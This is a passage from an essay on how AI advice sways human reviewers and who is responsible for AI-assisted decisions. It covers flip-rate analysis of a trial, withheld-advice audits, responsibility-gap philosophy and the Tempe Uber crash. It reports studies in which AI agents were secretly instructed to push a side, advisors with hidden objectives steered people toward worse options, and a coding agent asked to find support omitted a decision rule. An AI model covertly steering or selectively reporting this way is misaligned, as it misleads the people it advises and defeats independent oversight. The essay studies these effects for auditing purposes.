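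For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined the agent's lean, meaning which of two defensible options it would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to bring up its lean unprompted and make the strongest case for it that the data allowed. It was told not to lie, invent data or conceal unwelcome results, and it could change its position if the evidence was clearly against it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips.

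They went with the agent's lean on 86% of the four analytical decisions. That figure needs care, because an agent with no influence at all would still have matched them half the time. The flip rate removes the coincidences. It is the change in the share of people choosing an option when the AI favours that option instead of its rival. Let $a$ be the share who choose option A when the agent favours A, and $b$ the share who choose A when the agent favours B. The flip rate is $a-b$. The follow rate $F$ averages the analysts who followed a lean towards A ($a$) and those who followed a lean towards B ($1-b$):

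$$F = \frac{a + (1-b)}{2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad a - b = 2F - 1 = 2(0.86) - 1 = 0.72$$

So the agent's lean moved the share choosing an option by 72 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 60 to 83. Suppose no analyst chose an option *because* the agent opposed it. Then in 72 of every 100 decisions, the analyst would have gone whichever way the agent leaned. In the other 28, the analyst's choice was fixed, and the coin matched it in half, or 14. An observer would therefore count 86 decisions as agreement. If some analysts did choose an option because the agent opposed it, the agent's lean swayed slightly more than 72 decisions towards its side, but never more than 86.

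In *AI advice and expert judgment*, Turner (2026) sets out the options for each decision. The last column of the table shows the formula applied to the follow rates that 新智元 reports.

| Decision | The two options | Followed the agent | Approximate flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% | 84 points |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally, or farms count by production | 90% | 80 points |
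| Method of comparison | Change over time against non-members (difference-in-differences), or a direct comparison with statistical adjustment | 82% | 64 points |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only, or the full membership | 81% | 62 points |

The result for the fifth decision, the recommendation itself, is much weaker. When the agent favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended extending it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured discontinuing it. Herdağdelen and colleagues put the effect at 17 points with a p-value of 0.069, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. The agent's lean also seemed to make analysts 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, but that result is even less certain (p = 0.110).

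By that stage, though, the analysts already had an estimate and a threshold from the board, so there was little left to argue about. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips on the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. Exploratory findings from 50 people deserve caution, but the mechanism is simple. An agent that influences the choice of measure and method can determine whether the estimate clears 3% without intervening in the final step.

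An auditor who tests only the final recommendation could therefore miss most of the AI's influence, such as the omission of the damp in the housing case.

### Switched views and borrowed reasons

In 38 cases, an analyst stated a preference before the agent gave its own. The analyst switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, compared with 6% when it agreed. The gap is too large to be explained by chance, but its exact size is uncertain because there were so few cases. Tamkin described one analyst who spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan before turning to the agent. The agent wrote the code, then argued for a different approach on two of the decisions. The analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation".

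Such reversals were the exception, because most analysts had not taken a position to reverse. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, notes that the agent stated its side first in 77% of decisions. In 39%, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, so an analyst who didn't ask might never have noticed there was a choice. This is the kind of framed judgment described for the housing officer.

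The trial can't distinguish people whom the agent persuaded from people who simply went along. Going along was not necessarily careless, because the trial was designed so that both options were defensible. An analyst who thinks yield per hectare and yield per unit of cost are equally good measures loses nothing, as far as she can tell, by letting the agent pick. But the cooperative's board will read the recommendation as the product of her judgment, even though a coin flip settled much of it.

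Afterwards, without access to the chat, the analysts answered questions about why they had chosen each option over the other. They recalled most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. In their explanations, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Average confidence was 71 out of 100 among analysts who had followed the agent on all four decisions and 73 among those who had departed from it at least once.

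The analysts were asked why they chose an option, and an argument can be their reason whoever thought of it first, so the 15% shouldn't be read as a measure of dishonesty. Someone explaining why she used a method she learned from a textbook probably wouldn't name the textbook. But the two figures together show how common adopted reasons can be, since the analysts' explanations mostly left out the agent even when they used its arguments.

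Asking reviewers how much they relied on the AI may not help much either. Turner draws this lesson from the trial, and an older experiment with estate agents supports it. Researchers gave the agents property listings with manipulated asking prices. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reports that the agents had seven to nine years' experience on average, yet the prices swayed them as much as they swayed undergraduates. The students admitted the prices had influenced them, while the agents largely denied it and credited the property's features and their own judgment.

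IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, says that the analysts' research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's effect either. A trial of 50 people could easily miss a moderate difference between novices and veterans, so this is weak evidence that experience makes no difference, but it does mean that a deployer can't assume its senior staff are immune.

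### How far the result generalises

The 72-point figure probably overstates the influence of an ordinary assistant, because the hidden instructions told the agent to take a side and argue for it. An agent without such instructions might mention both options or follow whatever the analyst proposed. The instructions made the agent argue harder, but an ordinary assistant would still have consistent preferences. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it a side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

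KIberblick lists other limits. The study used one task with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the methods but were new to farming. Almost a third had two years' experience of analysis or less. The researchers publicly registered their analysis plan, which guards against choosing a flattering analysis after seeing the results, but they did so only after the first 17 participants had started, which weakens the safeguard. It is hard to see how late registration could account for an effect of 72 points, but it matters more for results near the edge of significance, such as the one on the final recommendation.

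Intermediate choices also had an unusually large effect in this task, because each could move the estimate across a narrow threshold. If the true gain had been 15%, the same choices might not have changed the board's decision. In casework, the AI's influence over small steps will matter most for people close to a threshold, like the father in the housing case.

AI help also seems to have made the work better. Blind reviewers found serious errors of method or coding in 3 of the 50 analyses done with the agent (6%) and in 6 of the 11 done without it (55%). The median analyst took 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without. A gap in error rates that wide would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 trials, but the size of the benefit is much less certain. With only 11 analysts working without AI, the error rate for such work could plausibly lie anywhere between about 23% and 83%. According to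 新智元, those 11 chose to work without the agent, so they may also have differed from the others in skill or habits.

In a smaller study, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals use the same AI agent on a data-science hiring test while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output, and they finished less of the test. These findings are compatible with the Anthropic result, because everyone in this study used the agent. Analysts with AI help may make fewer errors than analysts without it, and among those with AI help, the ones who check its work may make fewer errors than those who don't.

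A high flip rate is therefore not evidence of harm. Both options in the Anthropic trial were reasonable, so the trial couldn't show whether the analysts would also have followed the agent towards a clearly worse choice. An experiment published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026 tested this with ordinary people. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes how Sahand Sabour, June Liu and their colleagues gave some AI advisors a hidden objective of steering the user towards an inferior option. Before and after getting advice, the 233 participants rated choices such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Advisors with the hidden objective shifted preferences towards inferior options by up to 38 points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones.

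In the financial scenarios, 87% of participants still called the basic misaligned advisor helpful, and 79% said the same of a version equipped with established influence techniques. So a deployer can't detect bad influence by asking staff whether they find the tool helpful. It has to measure separately whether the advice changes decisions and whether the changed decisions are better.

### Covert and open persuasion

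A field experiment on political opinion suggests that there are limits to how far an AI with a hidden agenda can push people. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three conditions. Some spent eight weeks with a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Others used an unmodified chatbot, and the rest used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

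Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those effects are equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points.

Other work confirms that AI is strongly persuasive when it argues openly. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with laypeople, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world-championship debaters in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance and stood to win £1,000. They were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. *Where is all the AI persuasion?*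 (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that the AI systems moved people's views about 5 points further than the debaters and canvassers did.

Although the coin flip in the Anthropic trial was secret, the agent argued for its lean openly, and the analysts could read every word and reply. In that respect the trial resembles the open conversations. The analysts also had to choose something within the hour and usually had no prior view to defend, whereas the chatbot in the field experiment was arguing against an opinion the user already held, on a topic that may seldom have come up. So the covert result doesn't contradict the trial, and it is evidence against the idea that an AI's influence comes from hidden intentions.

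Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli likewise argues that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world. These arguments are much less reassuring about sign-off than about elections, because a housing officer can't avoid the tool the way a voter can close a chat. Every file the officer has to open includes the tool's recommendation and its reasons.

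Hackenburg and colleagues' results also suggest that the AI systems did so well because they produced large quantities of information quickly. Coached experts could tie with an AI that had to write at human speed and length. If the same thing drives deference at work, a tool that gives three sentences of reasons should sway an officer less than one that gives a full page. No one seems to have tested this on reviewers, but a deployer could do so cheaply.

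### Several signatures and one model

Organisations often require a second signature on important decisions. Its value depends on the second reviewer judging the case independently. When both reviewers see the same AI advice, their judgments can stop being independent without either of them noticing.

Suppose three reviewers each choose between two defensible options, and that without AI each is equally likely to choose either. They will agree unanimously in a quarter of cases, since $0.5^3 + 0.5^3 = 0.25$. Now give all three the same tool with the same lean, and let each follow it 86% of the time, as the analysts did:

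$$0.86^3 + 0.14^3 \approx 0.64$$

Unanimity rises from 25% to 64%, although nobody has any new evidence about which option is better. A manager who reads three matching signatures as three independent opinions will be much too confident. The calculation assumes that the tool leans the same way for everyone. It probably often would, since 91% of the unmodified runs in the Anthropic trial produced the same five choices. If each reviewer's agent had flipped its own coin, as in the trial, unanimity would have stayed at 25%.

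According to IT之家, the researchers warn that teams using one model can reach a "false consensus" of this kind, which could weaken the independence of AI safety reviews. Hatmi (2026) writes in *The Flattening* that when a shared system is wrong, "everyone is wrong together", and cites a meta-analysis of 379 experimental conditions in which AI raised individual creative performance by 0.27 standardised units but lowered the diversity of the group's output by 0.86. Creative tasks differ from housing or insurance decisions, but an office could easily see the same pattern, where each officer's work improves but the differences between officers that used to expose mistakes disappear.

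There is good evidence that AI agents do not always converge. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human research teams had already studied with the same data. Each agent worked through the question 20 times. OpenAI's Codex matched the human teams in the diversity of its methods, and Anthropic's Claude Code tried nearly three times as many statistical models as Codex.

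The two findings can be reconciled. In the immigration study, a single run could try dozens of models and report them all, so it didn't have to choose among them. The cooperative's analyst had to settle on one measure and one method, and an agent that can list many approaches may still usually choose the same one. The versions of Claude and the tasks also differed. A deployer therefore has to check independence for its own tool, by running it repeatedly on the same files and counting how often the answer changes.

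Shared instructions can make separate approvals less independent, as much as a shared model can. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for findings that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs that declared support rose from 10% to 90%, while the estimates barely changed. The agent did this mostly by leaving out the decision rule that linked the estimates to the verdict. Giving the agents an anti-immigration point of view, by contrast, changed their choice of methods but not their verdicts. If a council sets its tool to "identify grounds for refusal", every officer may receive a slanted argument built on accurate facts, and a second officer who checks only the facts will find nothing wrong.

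At least one signature should come from someone who has not seen the AI's output. Giving the second reviewer a different model might help, but only if the two models tend to favor different decisions.

### Withholding advice at random

A council can't randomly choose which side its housing tool argues when the answer affects a real family, but it could run that experiment on closed files. For live cases, a gentler method is to hide the AI's advice in some of them. Untangled's newsletter essay *How does your organization know it's wrong* suggests withholding the AI's output in a random one in ten cases and having people do the analysis unassisted. The author wants this partly to preserve skills, but it also provides a running baseline to compare with the AI-assisted work.

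Here is how an invented trial might work. The council takes the next 400 applications and runs the tool on all of them. A random number then decides whether the officer sees the tool's output. In 200 cases she gets the summary, score and draft letter as usual, and in the other 200 she gets only the full file. Officers refuse 52% of the first group (104 cases) and 38% of the second (76 cases). The gap is 14 points. Its standard error is

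$$\sqrt{\frac{0.52 \times 0.48}{200} + \frac{0.38 \times 0.62}{200}} \approx 0.049$$

and 1.96 standard errors either side gives a 95% interval of about 4 to 24 points. The advice very probably increased refusals, but the council can't tell from this trial whether the increase was slight or dramatic.

Running the tool on every case, including those where the officer won't see the result, makes the trial far more informative. The council can then split the cases by what the tool recommended. Suppose it recommended refusal in half of each group:

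| Tool's recommendation | Refused when officers saw the advice | Refused when they didn't | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse (100 cases in each group) | 84% | 54% | +30 points |
| Grant (100 cases in each group) | 20% | 22% | −2 points |
| All cases | 52% | 38% | +14 points |

Almost all of the tool's influence was in cases where it recommended refusal. In the same figures, officers who saw the advice matched it in 82% of cases, and officers who never saw it would have matched it in 66%. An auditor with only the 82% figure could not have told how much of the agreement was deference and how much would have happened without the advice.

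The split also shows changes that the overall gap can hide. The gap is a net figure, so if a tool turned 20 grants into refusals and 20 refusals into grants, the gap would be zero even though 40 decisions had changed. A withheld-advice trial compares decisions made with the tool's advice to decisions made without it, while the flip rate compares decisions made under opposite advice and will usually be larger.

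Small effects take many cases to detect. Two hundred cases in each group give the council about an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 14 points, but the same chance of detecting a 5-point gap would require about 1,500 in each. The one-in-ten design collects unassisted cases slowly, although the large assisted group partly compensates. After 2,000 cases, 200 of them unassisted, the same refusal rates would give an interval of about 7 to 21 points for the gap. If each unassisted case takes 23 minutes longer, the average saving in the Home Office's asylum pilot, 200 of them will add about 77 hours of work.

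An officer who has used the tool for two years may have learned to weigh asthma the way it does, even in cases where she can't see its advice. Her unassisted decisions may then differ from those she would have made had the council never bought the tool, so the trial will probably understate the tool's long-run influence. This error is hard to remove, but starting the trial in the first weeks of deployment reduces it, as does including a few reviewers who have never used the tool.

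The 14-point difference doesn't show which group made better decisions. The unassisted officers may have been granting priority to people who didn't qualify. Auditors could check this by reviewing a random sample of decisions from both groups, without knowing which officers had seen the advice. If the assisted officers made fewer mistakes, the council has a case for keeping the tool and saying openly that it influences decisions.

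### From the trial to one refusal

The father of two will want to know whether the officer refused him priority because of the tool. A trial on other people's applications can't settle this, but it can set a minimum for the probability that she did. Statisticians call this the probability of necessity, meaning the probability that the officer, having seen the advice and refused, would not have refused without it.

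Sort all the applications by what the officer would do in each situation. She would refuse a share $q$ with or without the advice. She would refuse a share $m$ only if she saw the advice, and a share $r$ only if she didn't. The rest she would grant either way. The trial reveals two sums:

$$q + m = 0.52, \qquad q + r = 0.38$$

The refusals for which the advice was necessary are the share $m$. Since $r$ can't be negative, $q$ is at most 0.38, and so $m$ is at least 0.14. Hence

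$$P(\text{necessary}) = \frac{m}{q+m} \;\ge\; \frac{0.52-0.38}{0.52} \approx 0.27$$

At least 27% of the refusals made with the tool's advice would have been grants without it. The share is exactly 27% if the advice never leads an officer to grant a case they would otherwise have refused. If that happens in 6% of all cases, then $q$ is 0.32, $m$ is 0.20 and the share rises to 38%. The two totals are consistent with a share as high as 100%.

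The 27% minimum is valid only if the council assigned the advice at random and seeing it in one case didn't change how officers decided the next. The father's case must also resemble those in the trial, with the same version of the tool, the same policy and similar officers. Because of sampling error, with 200 cases in each group, the minimum could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 41%.

Resemblance causes the most trouble in practice, because the estimate depends on which group the investigator places the applicant in. Among applications where the tool recommended refusal, as it did in his case, officers refused 84% with the advice and 54% without it, and the same formula gives a minimum of 36%. The figure might be higher or lower for cases in which the summary omitted medical evidence, if the council had enough of them to calculate it. A narrower group fits him better but contains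 fewer cases, so the estimate becomes more relevant but less precise.

The Anthropic trial shows that this kind of evidence can be strong. At least 84 of every 100 choices that matched the agent's lean (0.72 divided by 0.86) would have gone the other way if the coin had landed differently. This figure can't be directly compared with the father's 27% or 36%, because it compares the agent with one arguing the opposite case, while his figures compare the tool's advice with no advice. His minimum would pass 50%, a common standard of proof in civil courts, only if the advice more than doubled the refusal rate.

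## Deciding who is morally responsible

Suppose the council's trial showed that the father would probably have received priority if the officer had never seen the tool's advice. The father would then know the likely cause of the refusal, but not who deserves blame for it, since people often cause harm without being at fault. A responsibility gap is a harm caused through a machine for which no one seems to deserve blame. Philosophers have argued for more than twenty years about whether such gaps exist.

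### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts with ordinary machines. An operator is responsible for what a machine does while it works as the manual specifies, because the manual tells her what to expect and so gives her control. If a man's candle burns down his house, he is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias argues that learning machines upset this arrangement:

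1. A person is fairly responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among suitable alternatives.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules while it operates, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict or control what it does in a particular case.
3. For some harms, therefore, neither of them is fairly responsible, and nobody else is either.
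4. Society will not give up these machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to blame people for harms they could not control, so morality and law need a new way to deal with such harms.

In a footnote, Matthias describes a "trivial solution", which is to have a human expert verify each output and take responsibility for it. The example is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Matthias argues that if every machine could have its own expert, nobody would need the machine. That doesn't hold for office software. The Home Office has an official for every asylum claim and still wants AI summaries because they save time. But Matthias also points out that a person can't supervise a machine that has more information than she does, and a housing officer who reads only the tool's summary is in roughly that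 position.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He assumes that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, because each side owes its enemies at least that much respect. He argues that no one can be held responsible in this case, because the programmers built a system to make its own choices, the commanding officer did not control this choice, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. He concludes that it would be wrong to use such weapons.

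Sparrow accepts that requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but expects the speed of battle to force that person out of the decision. Matthias and Sparrow therefore worry that human approval will often be unavailable. When a person does sign off, the question is whether she knows enough to be blamed fairly.

### Two denials

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich rejects the premise that the commander lacks control. He says a person controls an outcome if she can give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if she gave it and would not occur if she didn't. A commander who sends out an autonomous drone may not control whether it bombs particular soldiers, but she does control whether anyone in the area faces the risk. Himmelreich argues that this is enough to partly ground her responsibility.

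The argument works well against a council that says it never chose to refuse this father. The council chose to use the tool and set the threshold at 50, so it controlled the risk of bad refusals. The officer has even more control than Himmelreich's commander, because whether this particular refusal goes out depends on whether she signs. She lacks that control if her manager would have reversed her. She may also lack knowledge, which Himmelreich deliberately sets aside. For sign-off, then, the gap argument depends mostly on what the reviewer knew.

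Daniel Tigard makes a more sweeping denial in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), rejecting the assumption that something is missing when nobody is to blame. John Danaher summarises this reasoning as a dilemma in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022). If responsibility can be traced to a human, there is no gap. If it can't, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame either, the demand for someone to blame is mistaken, so there is still no gap. This contradicts Sparrow's moral premise that someone must be responsible.

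Tigard is right that a strong wish to blame someone doesn't prove that anyone is blameworthy. But the dilemma is less convincing when an organisation could have ensured that somebody knew what was happening. Even if no individual did wrong on the day, the father can reasonably complain that the council set up a process in which nobody would notice the damp. The people who set up that process can answer for it.

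Danaher thinks some responsibility gaps are welcome. Housing seems a promising case, since there are too few homes and any choice will hurt a family in need. A machine could in principle spare officials the burden of choosing. But sign-off leaves that burden with the officer while giving part of the choice to the machine.

### What a signature closes

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that the debate has focused on blame and neglected other kinds of responsibility. The last column of the table below applies the paper's four gaps to the housing case.

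| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise over the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who is fairly to blame | Nobody knew that the summary left out the damp |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the decision to another person | The officer can't tell the father why he scored only 46 |
| Public accountability | An explanation from a public body to those entitled to judge it | The provider won't disclose how the score works |
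| Active responsibility | People who see preventing harm as their job and are able to do it | The council assumes the provider checks the summaries, and the provider assumes the officers do |

The officer's signature appears to close the culpability gap because it names someone to blame. But signing doesn't tell her about the damp, so blaming her may still be unfair. Nor does it give her a better explanation to offer the father. The signature can also widen the active responsibility gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that people who can avoid blame have less reason to prevent harm. If everyone upstream expects the officer to take the blame because she signed, they have less reason to test the summaries.

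### When influence is an excuse

The tool's influence on the officer doesn't by itself remove her responsibility, because colleagues, textbooks and last week's cases influence everybody's decisions. Responsibility also can't require complete knowledge and control, because then hardly anyone would be responsible for anything. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, call the conditions of knowledge and control a "red herring" in the debate about AI, since cognitive science suggests that people often have limited insight into, and control over, their own actions even without a machine. A fairer standard is what the officer could reasonably have known and done.

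By that standard, not knowing about the damp is a poor excuse for the officer who signs after eight seconds if she had time to open the file and chose not to. If she had forty cases that day and a manager who punished slowness, much of the blame for her ignorance belongs to whoever set the workload. Even so, she signed a letter stating "I have considered the medical evidence", knowing she hadn't. She may deserve little blame for the refusal and more for that false statement, although the threat of losing her job would reduce her blame for both.

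She has a much better excuse for the framed judgment. She worked carefully but from false information, and the AI's influence supports an excuse most strongly here because it deprived her of knowledge she needed. The strength of her excuse depends on what she had reason to suspect. If the council had told her that the summaries were reliable and she had never seen one fail, she could reasonably trust this one. If a colleague had shown her three bad summaries the week before, she should have opened the file.

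The excuse mostly fails when the officer adopted the tool's reason as her own. She had the facts, including the damp, and considered the tool's argument before accepting it. She could have rejected it, so she is responsible for the refusal even if she would have granted priority without the tool. The same is true when a colleague persuades her. It may trouble her that a coin flip could have reversed the tool's advice, as it did for the analysts in the Anthropic trial, but which colleague she sits next to is also partly luck. She has a partial excuse if the tool gave her only one side of the case and she had no reason to think there was another.

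Deliberate manipulation adds a person with bad intentions. A manager who wants a shorter priority list might have the provider adjust the tool so that its summaries play down medical evidence. He is plainly to blame, because he knows what will happen and controls it. The officer has the same excuse as if the omission were accidental, because she has the same false picture and the same chance of noticing the problem. Her failure to notice is weak evidence of carelessness, since most people in the experiment with hidden-objective advisors still called the bad advice helpful. But if the manager had the tool persuade her with a sound argument and all the facts, she is responsible for accepting it, though he is still responsible for his scheme.

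The closest parallel to Sparrow's case would be a tool that deceives the officer although nobody intended it to, after the provider and the council had both tested it as well as anyone could reasonably expect. The culpability gap seems real there, but it covers far fewer cases than people usually suggest when an AI-assisted decision goes wrong, because in most organisations somebody skipped a test or ignored a warning.

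### Why blame is not a fixed sum

An officer is no less to blame just because the provider is also to blame, though people often talk as if the two shared a fixed amount of responsibility. If two officers each sign the same refusal without reading the file, each is as careless as if the other had read it. Compensation does work roughly like a fixed amount, since a loss of £10,000 is the same however many people caused it, and any share the provider pays reduces the officer's.

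Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2025), goes further and argues that AI harms usually leave too many responsible people rather than too few. Kiener focuses on answerability, which means that others can properly ask a person to explain and justify what she did. On this account, a person is morally answerable for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if she did nothing wrong. The main example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. He isn't to blame, but shrugging it off would be callous, and the parents are entitled to hear from him. He could answer simply that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control.

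Many philosophers would not call the driver answerable, because the accident doesn't reflect any judgment he made, and Kiener concedes that the argument for calling the driver answerable is not conclusive. But the argument fits sign-off well. The officer caused the refusal by signing it and had a duty to guard against wrong refusals, so she owes the father an explanation even if the tool misled her. The manager who set the threshold and the engineer who designed the summaries may owe him one too.

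Tracing the tool's influence can therefore show that other people are also responsible, without excusing the reviewer. If it shows that the summary misled her, she is less to blame because of what she didn't know, whether or not the investigator finds anyone upstream to blame.

### The Tempe crash

Elish's moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system, is named after the part of a car that absorbs an impact to protect the people inside. Many people now cite a crash in Tempe, Arizona, as an example. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed.

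The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated the crash, concluded in 2019 that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact. The agency thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

The investigators' records also showed that Uber had made many of the relevant choices beforehand. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, and had programmed a one-second delay before emergency manoeuvres to avoid reacting to false alarms. Some months before the crash, it had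 cut the operators in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but managers rarely reviewed the footage, and the test programme had no dedicated safety manager. The agency listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and ineffective oversight of its operators among the contributing causes.

In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

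The case fits Elish's term only partly, since a moral crumple zone is supposed to have had little control. Vasquez could have braked, and nothing in Uber's records makes it acceptable for her to have been looking at her phone. But Uber made one person the last safeguard in a job that consisted mostly of watching nothing happen, and it hardly checked whether she was watching. Those choices add to Uber's blame without reducing hers. The unfairness lies in how the consequences fell, because the prosecution reached only the person in the seat. (Criminal liability has its own tests, which a company can escape while still deserving moral blame.)

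A housing officer with forty cases a day is also a last safeguard, and someone else has given them too many cases to review properly. Investigators in Tempe could look beyond the operator because they had video of her, a log of what the software detected, and records of the company's internal decisions. If the council's file holds only the officer's name and the outcome, an investigator can easily identify the officer but will find it much harder to identify anyone else who shares responsibility.

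### How responsible overseers feel

An experiment in *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a tool's design affects how responsible its overseers feel. In the experiment, 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone, each watching ten 40-second flight videos. In every video, the drone got into trouble and six possible actions appeared on the screen. Participants had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. An AI system left all six actions available to one group. For the other groups, it greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. The correct action was always available in the first nine rounds. In the tenth, the researchers made the drone crash whatever the participant did. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7.

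People with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and the differences were statistically significant. They also felt they had contributed less to the crash and understood it less. The other groups' ratings did not differ significantly from each other, so people seem to have felt about as responsible with two actions as with six. Participants could always reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions.

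Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without reducing overseers' sense of responsibility, provided that a meaningful choice remains. But the ratings may partly reflect how often people had crashed the drone, rather than how much choice they had. The one-option group could pick only the right action in the first nine rounds, so it made better decisions and had seen fewer crashes by the time it gave its ratings. The other groups did not differ significantly from each other in accuracy either.

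The results on who else was responsible are less clear. According to the paper's abstract, ratings of the AI's responsibility did not change between conditions, but the results section reports a significant difference between the one-option and six-option groups. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not change. Faas and colleagues infer that participants treated the AI as a moral agent. That inference seems too strong, because people also say ice was responsible for a crash without blaming the ice.

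The rigged final round matters most for sign-off because nobody could have saved the drone, so a participant with six buttons had no more power over that crash than one with a single button. If the extra buttons made people feel more responsible anyway, a reviewer's sense of responsibility is poor evidence that she could have changed the outcome. An organisation could even produce that feeling by offering options that make no difference. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices. The study used inexperienced people in a simulation with no real consequences. It also measured only how they judged themselves, so it can't show whether the public or a court would blame them less.

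### Walton's authorship argument

In *The Decision No One Authored*, the independent researcher Luke Walton (2026) thinks that the search for someone to blame misses what has gone wrong. He describes a recruiter who uses an AI system to rank job applicants by whether they are likely to be a "high performer". She can override any ranking, and the firm can name her as the person who decided. But she inherited the definition of a high performer from old hiring data and the vendor's settings, and nobody at the firm decided that it was the right basis for this hire. Walton calls this an answerability gap, where there are plenty of people to name but none of them exercised the judgment for which the firm will hold the recruiter responsible.

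Walton's remedy is authorship, which means that someone has exercised judgment on what the system is for, what counts as a good output, what needs checking, whether to accept this output, and whether to stand behind the final version. Authorship in this sense doesn't require writing the words. People earlier in the process can settle the purpose and the standards once, but someone has to check the output, decide whether to accept it, and stand behind the final version in each case. A doctor who uses AI to draft her notes can meet these conditions because her profession set the standards and she corrects each draft against what happened during the appointment before she signs.

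An investigator can use Walton's distinction between adopting a standard and merely procuring one by looking for the meeting at which someone chose the 50-point threshold. If a housing committee debated the threshold and voted for it, the council adopted that standard, and the officer can properly rely on it. If 50 was simply the number in the software when the council bought it, nobody at the council chose it.

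Walton's account also fits the framed judgment well. Applied to the adopted reason, it implies that an officer who weighs the tool's argument against the whole file, under standards the council has properly adopted, is the refusal's author even if the tool changed her mind. Some will find this surprising, but it seems right as a judgment about responsibility. It does mean that the father can't tell from authorship how much the tool influenced the result.

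One weakness of the argument is that Walton gives two inconsistent tests for a genuine answerability gap. The first requires that nobody exercised judgment at any of the five points, but a later one requires a failure at only one of them. Almost no decision would meet the first test, since somebody usually chose something, but many ordinary office decisions would meet the second.

It is also hard to verify that anyone exercised judgment. Walton insists that someone must actually have confronted the choice, and that being ready to defend a standard is not enough. Minutes can show that a committee voted on the threshold, but not whether its members thought about it. Walton's own paper has the same problem. It discloses that several AI models helped with the drafting, and that Walton checked every claim and takes responsibility for the final form. Readers have to take the checking on trust,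 much as the father does with the officer's letter.

Walton's claim that blaming the recruiter is close to scapegoating holds only if the recruiter had no real opportunity to question the definition. If she had the time and standing to ask what "high performer" meant and didn't, she is to blame for failing to exercise judgment. Walton argues more persuasively that blame runs "downhill" to the front-line approver, who is nearest to the decision, easiest to replace and least able to pass the blame back up. The prosecutions after Tempe fit that prediction, although one case can't establish a general rule.

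### Officials have always signed other people's work

Ministers sign letters that civil servants wrote, and judges sign opinions that clerks drafted. If that is acceptable, why should signing an AI's draft be different?

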